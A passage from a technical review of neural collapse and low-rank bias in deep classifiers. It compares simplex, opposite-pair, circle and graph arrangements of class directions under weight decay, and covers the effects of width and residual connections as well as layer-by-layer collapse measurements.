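At the same smallest margin, the pairs and the circle have lower cross-entropy loss than the simplex, so the simplex can have a lower total loss only if its penalty is smaller. The cross-entropy loss on an example depends only on how far each wrong class's logit is below the correct class's. In the simplex, every wrong class is 1 below. In the pairs, eight are 1 below and the correct class's partner is 2 below. On the circle, only the two neighbouring classes are 1 below, and the rest are further below.

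### What is known about the optimum in linear layers

The comparison between simplex and pairs agrees with Theorem 1 of Garrod and Keating, which covers linear layers that are at least K units wide. It states that a simplex cannot be the global optimum if K is at least 4 and L at least 3, or if K is at least 6 and L is 2. The proof sets a simplex against opposite pairs with the same smallest margin. With K = 2m classes, the pairs have the smaller penalty when

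2^(2/(L+1)) < (2m − 1)/m.

For ten classes, the right side is 1.8. The left side is 2 when L = 1 and 1.59 when L = 2, so using pairs is better from L = 2 onwards. When K is odd, the unpaired class has its own direction, and the condition stays the same.

This theorem contradicts an earlier one by Dang and colleagues (2023), which concluded that a simplex stays optimal in an almost identical model. Their proof shows that the loss can't fall below a certain function of the singular values, and that only a simplex solution can reach this bound. Garrod and Keating object that all but one of a simplex's singular values must be equal and the last must be zero. The bound can be lower at singular values that a simplex can't have, and it is lower at those of the opposite pairs.

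Theorem 2 extends the argument to arrangements of any shape. It compares a logit matrix of rank p with one of lower rank q that gives every training example its highest logit for the right class. If the number of layers L is large enough and each matrix is scaled to minimize its total loss, the lower-rank matrix has the lower loss, unless weight decay is so strong that the best scale for both is zero. This is because the lower-rank matrix can be scaled up until all its margins exceed those of the other matrix, and it then fits the labels better. Scaling it up also increases its singular values, but with many layers the penalty depends almost entirely on the number of directions, and q is smaller than p.

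Theorem 3 describes how the optimum changes as layers are added. The total penalty grows with the number of layers L, so the outcome depends on how λ changes with L. If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/L, the penalty dominates and the optimal logits shrink to zero. If λ shrinks faster than 1/L, a sufficiently deep optimal network labels every training example correctly. Relative to the overall size of the logits, the singular values of the logit matrix are then zero or shrink exponentially with depth, except for at most r of them, where r is the smallest rank that allows correct labelling.

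For any K above 2, this smallest rank is 2. The circle shows that two directions are enough, and Garrod and colleagues prove that one is too few. If Z has rank 1, each example's logits are the same list of K numbers multiplied by a positive or negative factor. The right class must then have the largest or smallest number in the list, which is possible for only two classes.

Theorems 2 and 3 also hold when some classes have more examples than others. Neither specifies how deep the network must be, so they describe a trend and provide little information about networks with three or four final layers. Theorem 1 is more informative for those networks.

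### The same bias without weight decay

Low-rank bias may also have causes other than weight decay. Garrod and colleagues studied the linear model with cross-entropy and no penalty. In that setting, no finite weights minimize the loss, because once the network labels all its training examples correctly, enlarging the weights can always reduce the loss further. The important quantities are therefore the proportions between the weights as they grow.

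According to earlier theory they draw on, these proportions approach a solution, though not necessarily the best one, to the problem of finding the weights with the smallest total squared size that give every example a margin of at least 1. This is the same problem as in the ten-class example, so the same total squared sizes apply. Garrod and colleagues proved that a simplex is not the best solution for the values of K and L in Theorem 1, although it remains a local optimum.

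They also found that, as L grows without limit, the best solution is K classes evenly spaced on a circle. The proof covers only cases where the logit matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, all examples of a class have the same activations, and all activations have the same length. In simulations with L = 10, the runs that ended with two directions produced classes evenly spaced on a circle.

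These results describe the end of extremely long training. The distance from the final proportions shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the training time, so a real training run may stop well before these results matter.

The low-rank solutions also have a disadvantage that the training loss does not reflect. Their margins come from large logits rather than wide angles between classes, which Garrod and colleagues describe as trading discrimination for confidence. Large logits bring the probability of the correct training label closer to 1, but small angles leave less room for a new image's activations to differ from those of the training examples. Among 45 networks that Garrod and colleagues trained on MNIST, those with lower rank tended to perform worse on test images, though there were exceptions.

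### A cheaper arrangement for ReLU layers

Most networks have a ReLU or a similar function between their layers. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, so pairs of opposite directions can't pass through it intact.

*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda et al., 2024) proves a limit on the rank of weight matrices in general nonlinear networks trained with weight decay. When training converges, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the loss on the data, and each example contributes a gradient of rank 1 at most. If all examples of a class have the same activations in some layer, together they contribute only one direction, so every later weight matrix has rank at most K, the number of classes. If the activations are only close to each other, the matrices are close to rank K. This explains why a layer with thousands of units might use only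 ten directions for ten classes, but not why using fewer than ten would give a lower regularized loss.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, found a solution for ReLU layers that uses fewer directions than classes and has a lower total loss. They used squared error and left out the constants b. In this setting, deep neural collapse requires the class means to form an orthogonal frame in each of the last layers, which takes K directions. Their alternative uses only non-negative activations, which ReLUs leave unchanged.

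For ten classes, the construction starts from a graph of five points with a line between every two, which makes ten lines. Each point stands for a direction in the layer, and each line stands for a class. An image of a given class activates the two directions at the ends of its line equally, and none of the others. The class whose line joins points 1 and 2 is therefore (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the class whose line joins points 1 and 3 is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The layer can be much wider than five units, since several units can carry the same direction.

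Each class shares one point with each of six other classes. The cosine between two classes that share a point is 1/2, an angle of 60 degrees, so the interference is positive, unlike in a simplex or a pair. The remaining three classes share no point with it and are orthogonal to it.

The intermediate layers can act like linear layers and pass this code along using five directions, instead of the ten that an orthogonal frame needs. But under squared error, the target logits are 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, and these targets together have rank 10. A linear readout from five directions cannot produce them, so the network has to recover the missing directions before the logits.

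The last ReLU does this. In the simplest version, the last hidden layer has ten units, one for each pair of points. The unit for points 1 and 2 gives a weight of −1 to directions 1 and 2, and a weight of +1 to directions 3, 4 and 5. Before the ReLU, its value depends on the class:

| Class of the image | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −2 | 0 |
| Any of the six classes that share one point with 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
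| 3–4, 3–5 or 4–5 | 2 | 2 |

Before the ReLU, the ten units together still have rank 5, because they are linear combinations of five directions. Replacing −2 with 0 in each unit raises the rank to 10. The last weight matrix can then separate the classes completely. For class 1–2, it can add up the units for 1–2, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5, and subtract half of each of the other six. The result is 6 for images of class 1–2 and exactly 0 for images of every other class, and a rescaling turns the 6 into 1. (With weight decay the optimal readout is slightly different, since the penalty makes a perfect fit too expensive.)

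The class means in the last hidden layer still overlap, but less than before. Classes that share a point now have a cosine of 1/3, and the others remain orthogonal.

### When the graph solution beats an orthogonal frame

A complete graph with r points has r(r − 1)/2 lines, so the number of directions grows only with the square root of the number of classes. For example, 45 points give 990 lines, one for each of 990 classes. When the number of classes doesn't fit a graph exactly, Súkeník and colleagues either give the leftover classes orthogonal directions or remove some classes from a larger graph.

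Their Theorem 5 states that the graph solution has a lower loss than deep neural collapse if K is at least 10 and L is 3, or if K is at least 6 and L is at least 4. The theorem assumes that every layer has at least K units, which is enough room for the orthogonal frame, so a lack of width can't explain the frame's higher loss.

The theorem also describes how the gap grows with the number of classes. Apart from a constant factor, the loss of the graph solution divided by that of deep neural collapse is at most

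K^((3 − L)/(2(L + 1))).

This holds as long as the weight decay is weak enough to keep the collapsed solution's loss below 0.499. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. The exponent is 0 when L = 3, −1/6 when L = 5 and −1/4 when L = 7, so adding classes has a larger effect in deeper networks.

The orthogonal frame remains optimal when there are only two classes or when L is 2. In other cases the theorem shows that deep neural collapse is not optimal, but it does not identify the best solution. The graph solution is not always optimal either. For 6 and 15 classes, training found similar arrangements with slightly lower losses. With 15 classes and L = 7, training found a solution that used only three main directions in the early layers, while the graph solution needs six.

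One part of neural collapse still holds. Súkeník and colleagues proved that at every optimum, all examples of a class have the same activations in the last hidden layer. Low-rank bias affects how the class means are arranged, but it does not favor keeping examples of the same class apart.

The theorem compares solutions that have an orthogonal frame throughout the final layers with solutions that don't. Súkeník and colleagues observed overlapping class means in the last hidden layer in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't prove that these means must overlap at the optimum. For cross-entropy, Garrod and Keating proved that deep neural collapse is not optimal in ReLU layers if K is at least 10 and L is at least 5, or if K is above 16 and L is 4. Their proof makes a technical assumption about the average activation in each layer, which held in their experiments.

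### Ranks in trained networks

Súkeník and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds these solutions with fewer directions than classes. They started with the simplified model, then moved to image classifiers built by attaching a head of several fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet20. They measured the rank of the matrix of class means, which would be 10 if the means formed an orthogonal frame.

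| Network and data | What weight decay applies to | Weight decay | Rank of the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep unconstrained features model, L = 4 | All matrices | 0.004 | 5 to 8 |
| ResNet20 with four-layer head, CIFAR-10 | The head and its input activations | 0.005 in the head | 5 to 6 |
| ResNet20 with five-layer head, CIFAR-10 | All weights, as in standard training | 0.08 | 8 to 9 in the third head layer |
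| ResNet20 with five-layer head, MNIST | All weights, as in standard training | 0.04 | 5 to 7 in the third head layer |

In the simplified model, the training loss fell below that of deep neural collapse and came close to that of the graph solution. Within each run, the intermediate layers all had the same rank, and a few runs reproduced the angles of the graph solution exactly. Gradient descent also found the graph solution in a ResNet20 with the penalty on its head, and in a ResNet20 trained on MNIST with standard weight decay. Nothing in the training procedure refers to graphs, so this is strong evidence that the penalty favours such arrangements in real networks as well as in theory.

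The evidence is weaker for ordinary classifiers. Súkeník and colleagues describe the weight decay in the last two experiments as large. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below 10 only when weight decay was high. On MNIST, an easier dataset, training reached low-rank solutions easily and orthogonal ones with difficulty. The networks also had extra fully connected layers, whereas a standard ResNet has a single linear layer after its residual blocks. Wide layers in the head also make training less likely to find a low-rank solution.

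Theory and practice also differ in how they apply weight decay. The theory adds the penalty to the loss, but AdamW, a common optimiser, shrinks the weights in a separate step. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many modern optimisers now use the separate step by default, and that earlier work on neural collapse had not examined what difference this makes.

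For the CIFAR-10 networks with standard weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues also reported the effective rank, which counts weak directions less than strong ones. It fell from 8.96 in the first layer of the head to 6.88 in the third, then rose to 7.73 in the fifth. Measuring only the penultimate layer could therefore miss part of the compression.

Other experiments also found solutions with fewer directions than a simplex. Garrod and Keating attached a head of linear layers to a ResNet-20 and penalised only the head and its input. The trained networks had four notable singular values on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, compared with nine for a simplex. With standard weight decay of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the rank was again low and the average logits did not form a simplex. Garrod and colleagues varied the number of layers in a ReLU head with 50 units per layer. With one weight matrix after the ResNet,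 the effective rank of the average logits was about 9, as in a simplex. It fell as they added layers, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Do these arrangements count as superposition?

Whether opposite pairs and the graph solution count as superposition depends on whether the number of classes is compared with the width of the layer or with the number of directions in use. In a head with 64 units, ten classes don't outnumber the dimensions, so neither arrangement is superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it. But both have twice as many classes as directions in use, and they meet the broader definition of Prieto and colleagues, provided that only one class is present at a time.

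The geometry is a good reason to call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues' toy model also produced opposite pairs and polygons when it had too few dimensions for its features. In Garrod and colleagues' simulations, when a wide network with L = 4 ended up using r directions, its margins, adjusted for the size of the weights, were almost the same as those of a network with L = 1 and only r units. The capacity measure introduced for toy models shows how much the classes share dimensions. With ten classes, each receives 0.9 of a dimension in a simplex, 0.5 in an opposite pair, 0.4 in the intermediate layers of the graph solution and 0.2 on a circle.

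In the toy model, however, features share dimensions because there are too few for each to have its own. A deep classifier with a wide head has enough dimensions, and it represents the same ten classes whether or not they share. Sharing only reduces the total size of the weights. Overlapping classes in such a head therefore do not mean that the layer is full.

The graph solution also lacks an ability that makes superposition useful in the toy model, where a layer can often represent several sparse features at once. Classes 1–2 and 3–4 together would produce the same activations as classes 1–3 and 2–4 together, because both pairs use directions 1, 2, 3 and 4, so no decoder could tell them apart. This doesn't matter for a classifier with one label per image, but it would matter for features such as fur and wheels, which can appear in many combinations.

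We can even describe the graph solution as having no overlap between features, by treating its five orthogonal directions as the features and each class as a combination of two of them. In a trained network, classes might share a direction because their images have something in common. The theory provides no evidence for this, because its activations are free variables with no information about images. Exchanging any two classes leaves the loss unchanged, so the theory can't predict which classes will share a direction.

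"Class overlap" is therefore a more precise name for these arrangements than "superposition". We can also infer little from them about feature overlap, although weight decay also penalizes using the remaining directions for other features.

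## Why do trained networks often give each class its own direction anyway?

In several of the models above, packing classes into fewer directions lowers the sum of the training loss and the weight decay penalty. Yet many trained networks keep their classes evenly spread. The VGG networks of Papyan and colleagues were plain stacks of layers, which low-rank bias should affect, but their classes still approached a simplex.

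Trained networks often give each class its own direction partly because gradient descent can get stuck in a collapsed solution (one with deep neural collapse), and does so more often when layers are wide. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, can also remove the advantage of overlapping directions.

### How training gets stuck

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. It can stop where no small step helps, even if a distant set of weights has a much lower loss. At such a point, the slope of the loss must be zero, which makes it a critical point. The loss must also not curve downwards in any direction, which means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has no negative eigenvalues.

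Garrod and Keating checked both conditions in their linear model. By their Theorem 4, when weight decay is small and the layers have at least K units, some collapsed solutions are critical points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Each is either a local minimum or a saddle with flat directions, and gradient descent has difficulty leaving either. When L = 1, there are no such traps.

The penalty formula may explain why extra layers create these traps. With L = 3, a direction of strength s adds to the penalty in proportion to √s. Halving its strength reduces that penalty by only 29% and shrinks the margins of the classes that rely on it. Most of the reduction comes as the strength approaches zero, so a small step towards fewer directions can raise the total loss even when a large change would lower it.

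A collapsed solution also needs the right scale to be a critical point. If α is the margin between the right logit and the others, and n is the number of training examples per class, α must satisfy

λ n^(1/(L+1)) = α^((L−1)/(L+1)) / (K − 1 + e^α).

As α grows from zero, the right side rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. When weight decay is weak, two values of α therefore satisfy the equation, and Theorem 4 concerns the larger one. If weight decay is too strong, no value does, so training can't converge to a collapsed solution. For ten classes with five examples each and L = 2, this happens when λ exceeds about 0.05.

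Garrod and Keating trained this ten-class model with 70 units per layer and a λ of about 0.001. With the same settings, one run ended in a simplex and another in five opposite pairs. Their formulas give total losses of about 0.091 for the simplex and 0.080 for the pairs, so the first run stopped at a higher loss than necessary.

They also point out that both losses approach zero as weight decay does, so the difference between them becomes very small. But the relative difference persists. With L = 2 and ten classes, the total loss for the pairs stays about 12% below that for the simplex, no matter how weak the weight decay becomes.

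### Counting the solutions

Garrod and Keating propose that training so often ends in this trap because, in wide layers, collapsed solutions form a larger family than solutions with fewer directions.

Many different sets of weights produce the same logits, because a layer can encode its information about the classes in different directions as long as the next layer reads from those directions. An arrangement that uses r directions occupies an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional layer, which takes r(d − r) independent numbers to specify. If all r directions are equally strong, as in a simplex or a set of opposite pairs, the family of solutions has L × r(d − r) dimensions. Unequal strengths add somewhat more.

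For ten classes, the formula gives these numbers of dimensions per layer:

| Width d | Simplex (r = 9) | Opposite pairs (r = 5) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 45 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 189 | 125 | 1.51 |
| 70 | 549 | 325 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 8,919 | 4,975 | 1.79 |

In a layer of ten units, a simplex leaves only one dimension free, so there are few ways to place it. Each additional unit adds nine dimensions to the simplex family and five to the family of pairs. Theorem 5 generalises this to any arrangement whose rank r is at least 2 and below K − 1. The ratio of the simplex family's dimension to that of the other arrangement's family starts below 1, rises with every added unit, and approaches (K − 1)/r.

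Experiments in the linear model, with ten runs per setting, agree with the trend. Collapse was unlikely in narrow networks and became more likely as width increased. It also tended to become more likely as weight decay decreased. The average rank followed the same pattern. In solutions with ranks between those of the pairs and the simplex, some classes formed a small simplex and the rest formed opposite pairs.

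Garrod and Keating acknowledge that this explanation is only a heuristic. We can't infer from a family's dimension how many starting points lead to it. At 70 units, the simplex family has 1.7 times as many dimensions as the family of pairs, yet some training runs ended in pairs. Garrod and Keating also tested whether training tends toward collapsed solutions because the loss around them is unusually flat. They proved that the loss flattens at the same rate around both arrangements as weight decay approaches zero, so flatness alone doesn't seem to explain the preference.

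A fuller explanation has to follow how the weights change during training. Garrod and colleagues did this for deep linear networks without weight decay, starting from weights chosen to make the singular values easier to track. Early in training, these values repel one another, which drives the network towards low-rank solutions. Extra depth shrinks the set of starting points from which training reaches neural collapse (its basin of attraction). Greater width has the opposite effect in randomly initialised networks, biasing training towards higher-rank solutions.

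The effect of width may come from the random starting weights. A random matrix with 1,000 rows and ten columns stretches its strongest direction only about 1.2 times as much as its weakest. In a random ten-by-ten matrix, the ratio is usually much larger. A wide network therefore starts with directions that are closer to equal in strength, as they are in a simplex.

### Extra width can lead to a higher loss

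Width has a similar effect in models with ReLU layers and squared error. Súkeník and colleagues (2024) trained a deep unconstrained features model with L = 4 and K = 10 five times at each of several widths. As width increased, more runs ended in an orthogonal frame, even though that frame has a higher loss than the overlapping solutions. Wider models therefore tended to finish training with a higher loss.

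The wider models could have matched the narrower ones, since a wide layer can copy a narrow one by leaving its extra units at zero. The lowest possible loss therefore never rises with width, but in this model extra units make gradient descent less likely to reach it.

However, having enough room for every class doesn't guarantee collapse. The L = 4 runs that ended with ranks of only 5 to 8 had 30 units per layer, three times as many as an orthogonal frame needs.

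Weight decay counteracts the effect of width. In a model with L = 4 and 15 classes, stronger weight decay led to a lower average rank. Súkeník and colleagues sometimes found the orthogonal frame when weight decay was very small, but never when it was very high. This fits Garrod and Keating's result for linear layers, where sufficiently strong weight decay leaves no collapsed solution at which training could stop.

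Whether each class gets its own direction also depends on the number of classes and layers. With L = 3 and up to six classes, Súkeník and colleagues found no solution better than the orthogonal frame. With L = 4, gradient descent found better solutions for as few as three classes. As they added classes or layers, low-rank solutions became more common and orthogonal frames became difficult to find. Experiments with ten classes may therefore overestimate how often collapse occurs in a network with hundreds of classes and several plain layers at the end.

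The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. When Súkeník and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay only on the head and its input, higher learning rates tended to give lower ranks, but they ran each setting only twice. With standard weight decay, they found no clear relation, partly because training diverged at large learning rates. Widening the head also had less predictable effects than in the simplified model, since it changes the head's share of the network's parameters.

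The dataset also matters. Low-rank solutions were easier to reach on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and the unconstrained features model can't explain this difference because it contains no images. The difference may partly depend on how hard it is for the earlier layers to produce suitable activations.

### Why residual connections change the cost

In a plain stack, every layer has to pass on all the information that later layers need. A layer whose weights are all zero erases the signal, so each direction adds to the penalty at every layer. A residual block instead adds its output to its input:

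h′ = h + f(h)

The weights in f only have to produce the change in h from one block to the next. If they are zero, the block passes h on unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty.

Súkeník and colleagues (in their 2025 paper) illustrate the difference with single numbers. Suppose that a network has to multiply its input by 16. In a plain chain, each layer multiplies by a weight w. In a residual chain with one weight per block, each block multiplies by 1 + x. With two weights per block, it multiplies by 1 + uv. The smallest possible sums of squared weights are:

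| Layers or blocks | Plain chain | Residual, one weight per block | Residual, two weights per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 22.6 | 0.57 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 105.7 | 0.08 | 5.6 |

The sum of squared weights in a deep plain chain grows with its length because each weight has to stay close to 1. In a residual chain with one weight per block, each of the L blocks needs a weight of only about a/L, where a is the natural logarithm of 16, so the sum is about a²/L and approaches zero as L grows. With two weights per block, each weight has to be about √(a/L), and the sum approaches 2a, or about 5.5.

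In a network without residual connections, removing a direction reduces the penalty in every layer. In a deep residual network with one linear layer per block, the total penalty for moving the activations to any arrangement can be close to zero. The choice between arrangements then depends almost entirely on the last weight matrix and the training loss, as in the original unconstrained features model, where a simplex or an orthogonal frame is optimal.

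### What the theorem for ResNets and transformers covers

Súkeník and colleagues turned this idea into a proof about complete networks trained on data. They studied ResNets and transformers with LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales each example's activations to have a mean of zero and a fixed length. In the version with one linear layer per block, a ResNet block computes

h′ = LayerNorm(h + ReLU(Wh + b)).

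In transformers, the condition requires one linear layer in the fully connected part of each block and allows one or two in the attention part.

For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues proved that all global optima approach neural collapse as the number of blocks grows, even if the weight decay stays the same. As in the unconstrained features model, the loss and the constants b determine whether the class vectors form a simplex or an orthogonal frame. The proof requires that classes be equally common and that no two training images be identical. For transformers that process text, identical contexts must have the same label. Weight decay doesn't apply to the constants or the initial embedding layer.

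The proof uses a network whose loss comes close to the best loss in the unconstrained features model. Each group of blocks in this network moves one training example along a smooth path to its target position. Splitting the same movement over more blocks makes every step smaller, so the total penalty falls roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of blocks. The distance between the global optima and perfect collapse then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L, apart from logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the distance requires about four times as many blocks.

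Moving examples one at a time is only a proof technique, and we have no reason to expect trained networks to work this way.

With two linear layers per block, the penalty for moving the activations doesn't disappear. The theorem therefore requires weight decay to shrink faster than 1/log L in every layer except the last, where it stays fixed.

Súkeník and colleagues explain why constant weight decay can prevent full collapse in this case. If the activations are a small distance ε from perfect collapse, closing the gap improves the training loss by an amount proportional to ε², but the weights needed to close it add a penalty proportional to ε. For an ε of 0.01, the improvement is on the order of 0.0001 and the penalty is on the order of 0.01, so the penalty outweighs the improvement. Making weight decay equally small in every layer doesn't solve the problem, because the improvement from closing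 the gap shrinks as well.

This limits what the theorem implies for common architectures. Standard ResNet blocks contain two or three convolutional layers, and the fully connected part of a standard transformer block contains two linear layers. Engineers usually train both architectures without reducing weight decay as depth increases. Standard ResNets also use batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm. For two-layer blocks with constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues know that the optimum doesn't approach full collapse on every dataset, but not how close it comes.

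### Depth in residual networks and plain stacks

Súkeník and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent produces the predicted pattern at moderate depths. They trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks and 64 hidden units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. They ran each setting with five random seeds for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In networks with one linear layer per block and constant weight decay, all three measures of collapse improved with depth: the spread within classes, the angles between class vectors, and the alignment of class vectors with activations.

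ResNets with two linear layers per block showed the same improvement on MNIST when weight decay shrank in proportion to 1/L. With constant weight decay, the measures barely changed with depth. These results agree with the theory and are good evidence that the penalty for moving activations matters in trained networks too. The film reviews are less informative about overlap because they have only two classes, positive and negative, and no arrangement of two classes has a lower penalty than a simplex.

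Depth can therefore have opposite effects on class directions. In plain stacks with weight decay, more layers favour fewer directions, but in the residual networks that the theorem covers, more blocks bring the optimum closer to a simplex or an orthogonal frame.

One network can contain layers with and without residual connections, as the ResNet20 classifiers with low-rank solutions did. Their fully connected head had no residual connections, so each direction still added to the penalty in every layer of the head. A standard ResNet has no such head and therefore lacks this source of low-rank bias. VGG networks have no residual connections at all, so their collapse must have another explanation, such as the traps in the loss surface and the effect of width.

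### How quickly networks collapse

Even when training leads towards a collapsed solution, it may end before reaching it. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured how long collapse takes in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Rupa trained the networks with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with squared error, and counted a network as collapsed when the spread of activations within classes fell below 1% of the spread between classes.

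| Setting | Values | Average epochs until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 383, 327, 310, 257 |
| Hidden layers | 5, 7 | 297, 340 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 380, 290, 297, never |

Each average comes from three runs. Wider networks collapsed sooner, and networks with seven hidden layers took longer than those with five. The networks with two or three hidden layers only had to reach a threshold of 5%, so their times aren't comparable with those of the deeper networks. Rupa nevertheless reports that networks with three hidden layers were the fastest, at 250 epochs, and concludes that an intermediate depth is best.

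The criterion also limits what these results show about class directions. A network whose class directions overlap can meet it, because it only requires each class's examples to be close together compared with the distances between classes. Rupa tracked the angles between class means in the baseline network, where they approached a simplex. The faster collapse of wide networks fits the other evidence on width, but it doesn't show that width keeps class directions from overlapping.

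Weight decay worked best at intermediate strengths. At 0.0005, the within-class spread stopped shrinking at about 3% of the between-class spread. By contrast, the ResNet20 classifiers of Súkeník and colleagues converged to their class means even with weight decay of 0.04 to 0.08. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so neither gives a general limit for weight decay.

The activation function affected how far collapse went. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, a variant that keeps a small fraction of each negative value, reached the 1% threshold. Networks with the smoother functions tanh and GELU reached only the 5% threshold, and those with SiLU, another smooth function, didn't reliably reach either threshold.

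The training loss mattered as well. In a test with cross-entropy alone, the within-class spread never fell below 7.6% of the between-class spread in 600 epochs, although the network labelled every training image correctly from about the tenth epoch. This shows that a network can reach perfect training accuracy without collapsing. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse under cross-entropy, so the result concerns Rupa's particular training setup. An attempt to extend the study to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 failed with all three optimiser configurations, and Rupa attributes this failure to the switch to squared error.

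Rupa also tested how stable the collapsed state is by multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 after the cross-entropy phase. This changed the average length of the penultimate activations from about 16 to about 5 or 49. In all nine runs, including three without rescaling, the length at collapse was close to 1.1, and the time to collapse didn't differ significantly. Training therefore corrects large changes in the scale of the activations. But rescaling leaves the angles between classes unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would also separate the class directions again if they were made to overlap.

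## How do class directions form from layer to layer?

In a trained image classifier, the classes usually become easy to tell apart well before the last hidden layer. The remaining layers then shrink the differences between images of the same class and move the class means apart. Nearly orthogonal class directions therefore form in the late layers. Earlier layers mostly hold features that are useful for many classes, so the number of classes is a poor measure of how much of their capacity is used.

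In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) took a VGG-19 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and trained a separate linear readout on each layer's activations. The readout at the seventh of the 19 layers reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. Between the seventh and the eighteenth layer, the activations for each class moved closer to their class mean, the class means moved further apart, and the number of directions in which the activations varied substantially fell to about ten.

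### Four measurements at each depth

To follow this process, researchers freeze a network, pass its training images through it and record the activations after every layer. They then compute some or all of these quantities:

- The spread within classes relative to the spread between them. A common version is D = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), which is the first measure of neural collapse without the division by K.
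- The angles between the centred class means, compared with those of a simplex.
- The dimension of the activations. Masarczyk and colleagues used the numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest one.
- The accuracy of a linear probe, which is a new linear readout trained on one layer's activations.

Only the angles between class means show directly whether class directions overlap. A linear map can reduce the angle between two class means from 90 degrees to 30, and a linear probe can undo the change and classify as well as before. The separation measure D also doesn't reliably show overlap, because linear transformations leave it roughly unchanged, as He and Su (2022) point out in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*.

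### Does every layer contribute equally?

He and Su found that each layer of a well-trained network reduces D by about the same factor:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀

D₀ is the value of D for the raw images, D_l is its value after layer l, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The main experiments used 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The networks were fully connected and 100 units wide, or ten units per class. In a 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its starting value. Across nine networks, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

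These correlations overstate how general the rule is. For each network, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the one that fitted the rule best. The rule did not appear without batch normalisation, and it was less clear in a ResNet-18 than in smaller residual networks, which followed it only from block to block. Correlation is also a lenient test, because any steady decline scores well. In one experiment, He and Su trained the first ten layers of a network with the last ten frozen, and then the reverse. They present the result as a network that doesn't follow the rule, yet its correlation was still −0.971. (It also had lower test accuracy than a normally trained network, 19.67% against 23.85%, although both labelled all their training images correctly.)

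Theory supports the rule in a narrow setting, deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under conditions that include balanced weights, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread in these networks falls at least geometrically from layer to layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses a Bayesian model to predict the collapse measures in every layer for a symmetric kind of input data.

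Activation functions can upset this equal division of class separation among layers, which Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) call "brittle" in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*. They trained networks on MNIST with activation functions that ranged in six steps from linear to ReLU. They also varied the randomness of training through the learning rate, the batch size, dropout (which switches off random units) and noise in the data and labels. With a ReLU and little randomness, most of the separation happened in the layers near the output. More randomness spread it evenly across the layers, and still more shifted it towards the layers near the input.

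Shi, Pan and Dokmanić reproduce these patterns with a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled at the output end. Each spring represents a layer, and its stretch represents how much that layer contributes. Friction at each block represents the nonlinearity and absorbs part of the pull, so the springs furthest from the output stretch least. Random shaking reduces the friction and makes the springs stretch more evenly. If friction is stronger against backward movement than against forward movement, enough shaking makes the springs near the input stretch most. The chain is an analogy, not derived from a network's equations, but it fits a finding that the constant-factor rule can't explain. Depending on the training settings, the same network trained on the same data can separate its classes mostly in the early layers, mostly in the late layers, or evenly across layers. Test accuracy was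 highest when the layers contributed equally.

### Spread and angles follow different schedules

Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse only at the end of the network. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) also measured the earlier layers and found that within-class covariance shrinks relative to between-class covariance with depth.

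Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the spread within classes and the angles between class means separately. They trained a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a fully connected network with 4,096 units per layer on five image datasets, using squared error and very little weight decay. The spread fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles kept approaching those of a simplex through the whole depth of the network. The share of images for which the nearest class mean gave a different label from the network's own also levelled off, but later than the spread did. This suggests that the wider angles in the deeper layers still help to classify the training images.

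This order matters for overlap because a layer in the middle of the network can hold ten tight clusters whose centres are still at uneven angles, which later layers then even out. The levelling-off also conflicts with He and Su's constant factor, under which D should keep falling to the last layer. The conflict may come from the training settings, as the results of Shi, Pan and Dokmanić suggest. The two studies used different widths, training sets and normalisation, and He and Su selected their learning rates for good fits.

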